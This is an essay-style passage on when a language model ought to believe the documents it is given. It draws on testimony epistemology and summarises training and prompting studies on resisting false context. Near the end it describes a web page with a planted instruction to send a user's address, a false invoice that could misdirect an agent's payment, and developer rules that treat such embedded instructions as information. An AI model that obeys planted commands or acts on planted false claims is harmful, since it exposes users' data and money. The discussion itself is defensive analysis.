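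People can check a few things directly. If a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer can go to his house and see it. A model trained only on text has never checked anything this way. It could check a document only against what it learned from other documents, some of them written by people who were joking, selling something or lying. Faulkner points out that memory and testimony differ because it is irrational to disbelieve one's own memory without a reason to distrust it, whereas a speaker can have good reasons to say something she doesn't believe. A model's stored knowledge works like memory when the model answers a question, but it consists largely of what other people chose to write.

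The Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation requires positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. A text-only model could then hardly ever be justified in believing a document. It would have as little justification for most of its stored answers, so preferring them to the document would not help.

Fricker's version does not have this consequence. She agrees that nobody can establish the reliability of testimony from outside it, since everyone acquired language and a picture of the world by trusting others. But she thinks hearers don't need to, because they can check one speaker without circularity as long as they don't rely on that speaker's testimony. They can use everything they have learned from other people. A model could likewise use what it learned from thousands of other writers to judge the author of the bridge page.

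To demand positive reasons before believing a document, a model would need to know which of its beliefs came from the document's author. People sometimes remember where they learned something, but a model's weights don't record which document supplied which fact. This makes agreement between a document and stored knowledge hard to interpret. Suppose the document has an 88% chance of being right, the stored answer has a 60% chance, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. If the two are independent, their agreement makes the answer about 99% likely to be right. If the model learned its answer from an earlier copy of the document, the two were bound to agree, and the answer is still only 88% likely to be right. Two web pages can share a source in the same way, so a second search result is often weaker confirmation than it seems.

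A model that can do more than read can check some claims independently. It can run a program to see whether the documentation is accurate, recalculate the totals in a report, or compare a caption with its photograph. None of these checks would help with the date of the bridge, because any record the model looked up would be further testimony.

### Files that nobody else can confirm

The third objection is that the view forbids too much. A traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and the stranger says it is three blocks down the road. The traveller seems justified in believing this, although she knows nothing about the stranger and little about whether people there answer such questions honestly. A defender of the view can reply that she has other information, such as that the stranger had nothing obvious to gain by misleading her and that people usually know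 the streets around them.

A private file, such as an employee's leave policy or a patient's blood results, is harder to confirm because the model has no second copy to compare and no public reputation to consult. If the model required independent confirmation, it would refuse to help with many of the documents people most need help with.

The model still has the same kind of reasons as the traveller. The employee probably downloaded the policy from her employer, she has little reason to alter it, and she will face the consequences if it is out of date. These are reasons to trust this source now, so the objection defeats only a policy that recognises very few kinds of reasons, such as one that accepts only publishers on an approved list. But if reasons this weak are enough, the anonymous blogger may qualify too, since he has no obvious motive to lie about a bridge. The private file then mainly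 shows that the standard is hard to set, because one low enough to admit the file may also admit sources that the positive-reasons view was supposed to exclude.

Michaelian (2010) argues in *In defence of gullibility* that research on how well people detect deception implies that a hearer who monitors speakers for trustworthiness does no better than one who trusts them blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists dispute this reading of the evidence. If Michaelian is right, demanding that hearers assess speakers adds work without making their beliefs more reliable. His argument concerns people, who judge mainly by a speaker's manner, and a model could use dates, authorship and cross-references instead. But simply requiring reasons would not much improve models that barely favor reliable news sites over unreliable ones.

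### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) tries to keep the plausible part of each view. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but they only have to be good enough that it is not irrational for her to rely on the speaker. The speaker must also actually be reliable, because even excellent reasons to trust someone do not guarantee that what she says is reliable. A hearer who has known a friend for ten years and always found her honest can still receive a badly mistaken report from her. Lackey's *It Takes Two to Tango* applies the question to writing as well as speech.

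For Lackey, a reliable speaker is one whose statements are reliable, even if her beliefs are not. She argues that people can learn facts from someone who doesn't believe what she is saying (Zimmerman 2008, reviewing *Learning from Words*). In one of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher named Stella teaches her pupils what the textbooks say about human evolution, and the pupils can gain knowledge from her that she doesn't have.

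Lackey's theory is easier than Burge's to apply to machine-written pages, because Burge's argument depends on a page having a rational source, while Lackey's theory depends on whether pages produced this way are reliably true. If a weather service's program writes accurate forecasts, a reader can learn from them without deciding whether the program believes anything.

In another of Lackey's examples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. A model that accepted every supplied document would be in Quinn's position. Most of its beliefs might be true, but by Lackey's standard they would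 not amount to knowledge, however good the documents were.

Lackey's requirement for the hearer is vague on the question that matters most for the bridge page, which is whether a tidy layout, a plausible date and no advertising give a reader enough reason to rely on a page. Critics suspect that some compromises of this kind face the objections to both of the views they combine. If the standard is very low, the blogger passes, and if it is higher, the traveller and the small child fail. A numerical comparison can't settle what knowledge requires, but it can show how many correct answers a model would lose under a stricter or looser standard.

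### Comparing two policies on 1,000 questions

As an invented example, suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, each with one document that gives an answer. Of the documents, 700 carry some mark of reliability, such as a named publisher with a good record, and 98% of these are true. The other 300 have no mark, and 88% of these are true. Without documents, the model would answer 60% of the questions in each group correctly.

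| Policy | Right on the 700 marked | Right on the 300 unmarked | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every document | 686 | 264 | 950 |
| Require the mark, otherwise use the stored answer | 686 | 180 | 866 |
| Always use the stored answer | 420 | 180 | 600 |

Accepting every document gives 84 more right answers than requiring the mark. Marked documents are more accurate than unmarked ones, but even the unmarked ones are much more accurate than the model's memory. If the mark carried no information and all the documents were 95% true, requiring it would give 845 right answers instead of 950, an even larger loss.

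Requiring the mark becomes the better policy when unmarked documents become less reliable than stored answers. If *u* is the share of unmarked documents that are true, accepting everything gains 300 × (*u* − 0.6) right answers over requiring the mark. The policies tie at 866 right answers when *u* is 60%. At 50%, accepting everything gives 836, while requiring the mark still gives 866. Someone would have to replace 96 of the 300 unmarked documents with false ones to bring about this change.

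Stored answers should be judged by their accuracy on questions that come with unmarked documents. That accuracy may be far below the model's average, because people look up what they don't know and give models files about things that were never public. The model's stored answer about the employee's leave policy is little more than a guess, so even a mediocre document would be more accurate. For a well-known historical date, the stored answer may be right 99% of the time, and an unmarked page would have to be right even more often to be the better source.

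A model could do better than either policy if it could tell when its memory is reliable. Suppose its memory is strong on half of the 300 questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and weak on the other half, where it is right 30% of the time, so its average is still 60%. If half of the unmarked documents are true, a model that keeps its strong memories and otherwise accepts the documents gets 210 of the 300 right. Its total is then 896, compared with 836 for accepting everything and 866 for requiring the mark. This policy is also closer to what Burge's principle permits, because a strong memory is a reason against a document that contradicts it.

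These figures are compatible with Hume's demand for reasons, because a model that has learned that unmarked documents are usually 88% true has a positive reason to accept them. That reason covers a class of documents, so it is broader than a reason to trust one author and narrower than a reason to trust testimony in general. The result counts only against policies that don't treat such a record as a reason. If only the designers know the record, the model's acceptance is just as accurate, but only the designers have the reason, so Fricker would not say that the model's beliefs are justified.

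### When the model can decline to answer

Hume's followers say that a hearer who lacks positive reasons to trust a speaker should suspend belief, rather than fall back on memory. A model can do something similar by declining to answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad an error would be.

Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost *w*, and an abstention earn nothing. If a document is right with probability *r*, accepting it earns *r* − (1 − *r*)*w* on average. This is above zero only when

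*r* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, accepting a document is better than abstaining whenever the document is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is four times the reward, the document must be more than 80% reliable, and at nine times the threshold is 90%. The unmarked documents in the example are 88% reliable, so a model should accept them until the penalty is about 7.3 times the reward. It should accept the marked ones until the penalty is 49 times the reward.

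| Cost of an error (*w*) | Reliability needed | Accept every document | Require the mark, otherwise use memory | Require the mark, otherwise abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 900 | 732 | 672 |
| 4 | 80% | 750 | 330 | 630 |
| 10 | 91% | 450 | −474 | 546 |
| 20 | 95% | −50 | −1,814 | 406 |

The positive-reasons policy does better when the penalty for errors is high, but only if the model abstains on the unmarked questions. Answering them from memory is worse than abstaining once the penalty for an error exceeds 1.5 times the reward for a right answer, because the stored answers are only 60% reliable. A developer who tried to make a model cautious by teaching it to fall back on memory would make it less safe than a model that believed every document.

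Fricker also noted that people are less ready to accept a claim without checking the speaker's credentials when a lot depends on whether it is true, and that a fuller account of justified belief would have to include this. She argued that if a significant percentage of some kind of thing lacks a property, nobody should infer that a particular one has the property just because it is of that kind. The threshold makes this principle more precise by determining which percentages are significant. An error rate of 12% in documents is significant if a patient is asking about a drug dose, but probably not if someone wants the date of the bridge for a pub quiz.

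The simple formula also leaves out the harm of declining to answer. If that harm is *c*, accepting a document is better when *r* exceeds (*w* − *c*)/(1 + *w*). With *w* at 4 and *c* at 1, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. The employee who needs to book her holiday today may be in roughly this position, since a refusal leaves her to work through the policy herself. The quiz player loses almost nothing if the model declines to answer, but he also loses little if it gives him a wrong date.

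## Can training produce a better default?

Training on gold passages rewards a model for deferring to the documents it is given. To teach it to be more selective, developers need some documents that are wrong, with the true answer marked as correct. Researchers have built such data in several ways since 2024, while others have tried to get a similar effect by prompting the model or changing what it has memorized. Most of these methods have a drawback, because a model that rejects more false documents usually rejects some true ones too.

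### Four versions of every question

A model that ignored every document would look robust in a test that contained only false ones. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four versions of each of 1,000 questions, most adapted from exam and reasoning tests. One version has no added text. The others add a misleading hint, a correct hint, or a related passage that doesn't give the answer. A hint can look like an answer key, a retrieved document, a lecture note or the user's opinion. For example, an arithmetic problem might come with a plausible wrong total that appears to come from the answer key.

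Their training method, SCOPE, uses a separate set of questions in the same format. It looks for questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong when it sees the misleading hint, and keeps both responses. Call the correct response *r*⁺ and the misled one *r*⁻. The method then applies direct preference optimisation, as *Context-DPO* did, but here the true answer is the preferred one. For an input *z*, the loss is −ln σ(Δ), where

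Δ = β [ln(π(*r*⁺|*z*) / π₀(*r*⁺|*z*)) − ln(π(*r*⁻|*z*) / π₀(*r*⁻|*z*))].

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response now, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct response gains probability relative to the misled one. SCOPE uses the same pair of responses with all four versions of the question and weights the versions equally.

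The table compares SCOPE with a prompt that warns the model about unreliable text and with the same training on only misleading versions. A flip is a question that the model answers correctly without added text but wrongly with the misleading hint.

| Model and method | No added text | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
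| Qwen3-4B, warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading versions only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading versions only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

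SCOPE roughly halved the flips in Qwen3-4B and cut them by a third in Llama-3.2-3B, without lowering accuracy when the hint was correct. The warning achieved most of that reduction without training, but it lowered accuracy with correct hints by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively. Each training result comes from a single run, so the difference of one or two points in flips between SCOPE and the warning may not be reliable.

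After training only on misleading hints, Llama-3.2-3B did worse with a correct hint (56.4%) than with no hint (70.9%). It seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint gave.

Sun and colleagues' balanced data penalizes avoiding the hint's answer but not ignoring hints, though they argue that it penalizes distrusting all context. The preferred response is the same in all four versions and is normally one that the model produced without any hint, so a model that solved each problem itself and ignored the added text would meet the objective perfectly. The trained models still made some use of hints. SCOPE's Qwen3-4B got 5.0% of the questions wrong without hints, and correct hints fixed at least 3.1 percentage points of those errors. This tendency must have remained from earlier training, since SCOPE provided little incentive to learn it.

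SCOPE is closest to the norm of accepting testimony while monitoring it for signs of error. But the model monitors for only one sign, disagreement with its own solution. This sign is excellent for arithmetic problems but no use for facts the model can't work out itself, such as the date of a village bridge.

### Weighing a document against memory

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already set a similar goal, situated faithfulness, which means that a model should rely on a document or on its memory depending on how confident it is in each. They asked every question twice, once with a correct document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. A false document can't help a model with a question it can't answer from memory. Llama-3-8B answered 47.4% of the questions correctly without a document, so its best possible average was (100 + 47.4)/2,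 or about 73.7%. With a plain prompt to use the document, it scored 51.0%.

Some methods use a fixed rule to choose between the model's answer from memory and its answer from the document. One rule uses the document's answer unless the probability the model assigns to its answer from memory passes a threshold, much as Burge's Acceptance Principle lets a strong memory defeat a document. Another uses the document's answer only if the model's confidence in it passes a threshold, and otherwise falls back on memory. This is closer to the rival norm, which requires reasons before accepting a document.

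The rule that accepts by default did better for all three models, scoring 74.3% to 62.1% for GPT-4o, 66.9% to 53.2% for GPT-4o mini and 58.7% to 50.0% for Llama-3-8B. But this is a weak test of the positive-reasons view. The second rule measures confidence as the probability of the answer after the model has read the document, which is high whenever the document states its answer clearly, even if that answer is false. When Huang and colleagues instead asked the model directly whether its own answer or the document was correct, the two rules scored within 1.5 points of each other. This is unsurprising, since a model can only judge a document's correctness this way by consulting the same memory.

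GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better still without a fixed rule. A prompt for GPT-4o mini included a warning that the document might be wrong and placed the document after the question. Averaged over the six question sets, the model's accuracy rose from 10.1% to 46.2% with false documents and fell only from 93.3% to 91.6% with correct ones. The new prompt also dropped the plain prompt's instruction to use the document, which must explain part of the gain.

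Llama-3-8B gained much less from such prompts, and its reasoning on one question shows why. The question asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, and the false document said Philadelphia. The model correctly recalled his years as mayor of Chicago, then chose Philadelphia because the document included specific details about his time there. Anyone inventing a document can add such details, so they were hardly a reason to believe it.

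Huang and colleagues therefore trained the model to prefer better reasoning. When its own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document and asked it to explain why the document was right. That explanation became the preferred response. They then told the model, falsely, that the document was wrong and its own answer right, and its explanation of this became the rejected response. When the model's own answer was right, they reversed the procedure. Unlike SCOPE's data, these pairs directly reward the model for using a document when its memory fails.

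The model's average score rose to 62.4%, about halfway from the plain prompt's score to the best possible score. The written reasoning mattered, because training on final answers alone lowered the average by 7.5 points in a comparison run. On five of the six question sets, explanations written by GPT-4o also worked less well than the model's own. GPT-4o's explanations refer to facts that the smaller model doesn't know, so it could only learn to assert them.

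### When the extra doubt pays off

The average gives false documents half of the weight, which is far more than most users will meet. Accuracy with correct documents fell from 91.8% to 82.5%, and accuracy with false ones rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. If a share *f* of documents is false, the trained model gives more right answers only when

*f* > loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is the drop with correct documents and the gain is the rise with false ones. Here the threshold is 9.3/(9.3 + 32.1), or about 23%. The table works it out for each set of questions, comparing the untrained model under the plain prompt with the trained model.

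| Questions | Untrained model, no document | Correct document, before and after | False document, before and after | False share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 89.8%, 87.5% | 9.7%, 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0%, 85.3% | 12.0%, 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3%, 89.3% | 14.3%, 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3%, 76.3% | 12.0%, 36.0% | 31% |
| FreshQA | 32.7% | 91.3%, 70.0% | 2.7%, 29.3% | 44% |
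| ClashEval | 19.3% | 88.0%, 86.3% | 10.7%, 13.3% | 40% |

The threshold is lowest where the model already knows most of the answers. FreshQA includes many questions about things that change, the kind people most need documents for. On FreshQA, the trained model rejected so many correct documents that the training would help only if nearly half of all documents were false. If 5% of documents were false, the trained model would do worse than the untrained one on every set except RedditQA.

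These thresholds count all errors equally. Someone who thinks repeating a planted falsehood is much worse than missing a correct answer would accept the training at a lower share, though a wrong answer from memory also does harm.

### Judging documents or recognizing familiar falsehoods

A model could do well on these tests without learning to judge documents. It might have learned to spot the particular kind of falsehood used in training, or just to trust its memory more. Tests on unseen material can distinguish these possibilities only if the material includes new kinds of falsehood and accurate documents that contradict the model's memory.

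On FreshQA and ClashEval, which Huang and colleagues kept out of training, the trained model beat the untrained model given the same reasoning prompt by an average of 5.9 points. Its gain over the plain prompt, which just asks the model to use the document, was only 2.7 points on FreshQA and 0.4 on ClashEval. The questions were new, but the falsehoods were not very different from those in training. For FreshQA, as for two of the training sets, GPT-4o had rewritten correct documents to support a wrong answer.

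RedditQA offers a better test, because its false documents are posts in which people made real mistakes. In one run, the researchers left RedditQA out of training, so the model practised only on machine-made falsehoods. It scored 75.3% on RedditQA, compared with 65.1% before training and 76.7% for an otherwise identical model trained on such posts. The model may have transferred what it learned to a new kind of falsehood, but relying more on memory would explain the result just as well, since Llama-3-8B scores 76.7% on RedditQA with no document at all.

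Sun and colleagues tested SCOPE on 300 questions from each of three outside benchmarks. Two contain mathematics problems with irrelevant additions or altered wording, and neither includes a false document. The third has questions that test whether a model goes along with a user's stated opinion. After SCOPE, Qwen3-4B answered 60.3% of these questions correctly, up from 57.0%, but the rate at which it followed the user's opinion stayed at 18.0%. In Llama-3.2-3B that rate fell only from 14.3% to 14.0%. The training improved accuracy on unfamiliar material, but these results don't show that resistance to false claims carries over.

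SCOPE's data also couldn't have taught a model to judge sources. SCOPE deliberately gives misleading and correct hints the same style, kind of source and level of confidence, which makes the comparison fair because only the truth of the claim differs. But it also means that noticing a doubtful source can't lower the loss, and gold passages have the same problem.

The two sets of results are evidence that training can make a model better at checking a document against its existing knowledge. Neither group tested whether its models got better at rejecting false documents on subjects they had no knowledge of.

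### Prompts that ask for abstention

A model that can't check a claim might still decline to answer. Setiawan compared five ways of encouraging this in his three small models, which mostly abstained when the answer was missing but not when it was false. The table gives averages over the models and his two question sets. The last column shows how often a model wrongly abstained on questions it had answered correctly under the prompt that allows abstention.

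| Method | Answers given, one false passage | Answers given, supporting passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Prompt allows abstaining | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Prompt also asks for reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check passages against memory with a second model | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

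The prompts have the model judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage does. Step-by-step reasoning helped little because the model reasoned about the same question. In effect, these prompts leave default acceptance in place and add the kind of abstention that SQuAD 2.0 rewards. The zero in the table also doesn't show that allowing abstention reduced answers from supporting passages by 12.4 points, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

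The memory check is a version of accepting while monitoring. The model answers once from the passages and once without them. If it rates its confidence in the remembered answer below 50 out of 100, it accepts the passages. If it is more confident and the two answers differ, it abstains. This cut the answers given on false passages to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers. The models remembered few of these answers, so their confident memories were often wrong and made them abstain when the passages were right. Slight differences in wording could also make two answers with the same meaning count as different.

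The second model has a different weakness. It looks for passages that contradict the remembered answer, so it misses a false passage that matches a wrong remembered answer. In that case, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the planted name and the checker accepted it.

Despite these failures, prompting can help small models. Sun and colleagues halved the flips of Qwen3-4B, which has about as many parameters as Setiawan's smallest model. Their prompt warned the model that added text might be unreliable and told it to solve the problem itself if there was a conflict. The model could also usually solve the questions it was given. Setiawan's models had no such prompt and could not usually solve their questions.

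### Letting the user say when to rely on the text

Wang and colleagues found that some fine-tuning makes models use documents too little. For example, chat models overlooked a sentence about Dolores Park. The researchers' remedy was an indicator token, a marker that a user can add to a request when the answer should come from the supplied text.

To choose which training examples should carry the marker, they measured how much a small chat model attends to the user's text when processing each response. For every word of the response, they added up each attention head's attention to the user's text and took the highest total, then averaged these totals over the response. An example counted as dependent on the context if its average exceeded 0.6. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets passed. The researchers then added the marker to those examples and used ordinary fine-tuning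 on three models, so that the models learned to associate the marker with close reading.

With the marker present, accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. Llama-2-7B trained on one dataset found 70% of the key words in the sentence-finding test, up from 34%. A GPT-4 judge scored general conversation out of 10, and these scores rose in six of the nine combinations and fell in three, once from 6.5 to 5.7. The marked examples were few and unlike the rest, so a model could pick up their style along with the habit of reading closely.

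The marker lets the user tell the model to accept a document by default for a single request. That suits the tenancy agreement, since the user knows where it came from. It helps less with search results, which the user hasn't read. The model doesn't learn anything about whether a document is true, and the researchers used only accurate passages in their main tests. But the marker could at least make clear whether a question is about what a passage says or about what happened. Without it, the model would have more reason to treat the question as one about the world.

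### Removing the memory

Cohen and colleagues go in the opposite direction from SCOPE by removing names from the pretraining text. Their software replaces each name with a label such as "PERSON184" and uses the same label for repeated mentions in a document. It leaves dates and numbers unchanged. It also processes every question and document that users later supply, and restores the names in the model's answer.

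The 1.7-billion-parameter anonymized model, trained on 20 billion tokens, answered 1.9% of SQuAD questions without their passages, compared with 27.5% for the matching ordinary model. In a smaller run on 10 billion tokens, the researchers gave both models a search tool. On Natural Questions, the anonymized model searched 56% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary one. The evidence failed to support 13.2% of its answers, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

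This trains default acceptance in a very pure form. In the Taiwan passage, the software replaces both "Germany" and "Taiwan" with a label for a country, so the model sees practically the same text in the true and altered versions and can't react differently to them. It will name whichever country the passage named. Burge's principle would permit this belief because the model has no reason against it, and replacing the names guarantees that it will never have one based on which country was named.

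On FEVER, which tests whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, the anonymized model scored 95.1 out of 100 and the ordinary one 86.0. So it may be better at noticing that two supplied documents disagree. But when there is only one document, it has nothing to compare it with. Cohen and colleagues recommend such models for systems that search and use tools, but their main tests include missing and noisy evidence and no planted falsehoods. In such a system, whoever chooses the documents would have to do the checking that the model can't.

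### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat documents. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should judge each source. It may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. The rule for tools is worded much like the Acceptance Principle, but it applies to a kind of source that people already have reason to trust. The rule for websites requires the model to assess the source before believing it. Together, the rules are closer to Elizabeth Fricker's position, which allows defaults only where a hearer can expect competence. Following them requires models to judge sources, which they do unreliably, as the tests with news sites showed.

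OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is most definite about whether models should obey instructions in supplied text. In its 2025 versions, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic's constitution has the same rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that into account but should not follow them on the email's authority.

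Believing a document is different from obeying it. If a web page says that the village bridge is closed for repairs and that AI systems should send the user's address to the council, a model can consistently believe the report and disregard the command. A rule against obeying documents therefore doesn't determine which claims a model should accept.

The rule also doesn't stop a false document from affecting what a model does. An invoice might falsely state that the supplier's bank account has changed, without giving any instruction. A model that believes it and has permission to pay bills will send the money to the wrong account. Developers can test for obedience by planting commands in documents and counting how many the model follows. To prevent the mistaken payment, they would also have to test whether the model accepts the claim about the account.

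A model can even defer more to documents than to users, even though only users have authority. In the test by Sun and colleagues, misleading hints that looked like retrieved documents flipped 25.5% of the answers that GPT-5.5 had got right on its own. The same kind of hint flipped none when it was presented as the user's own belief.
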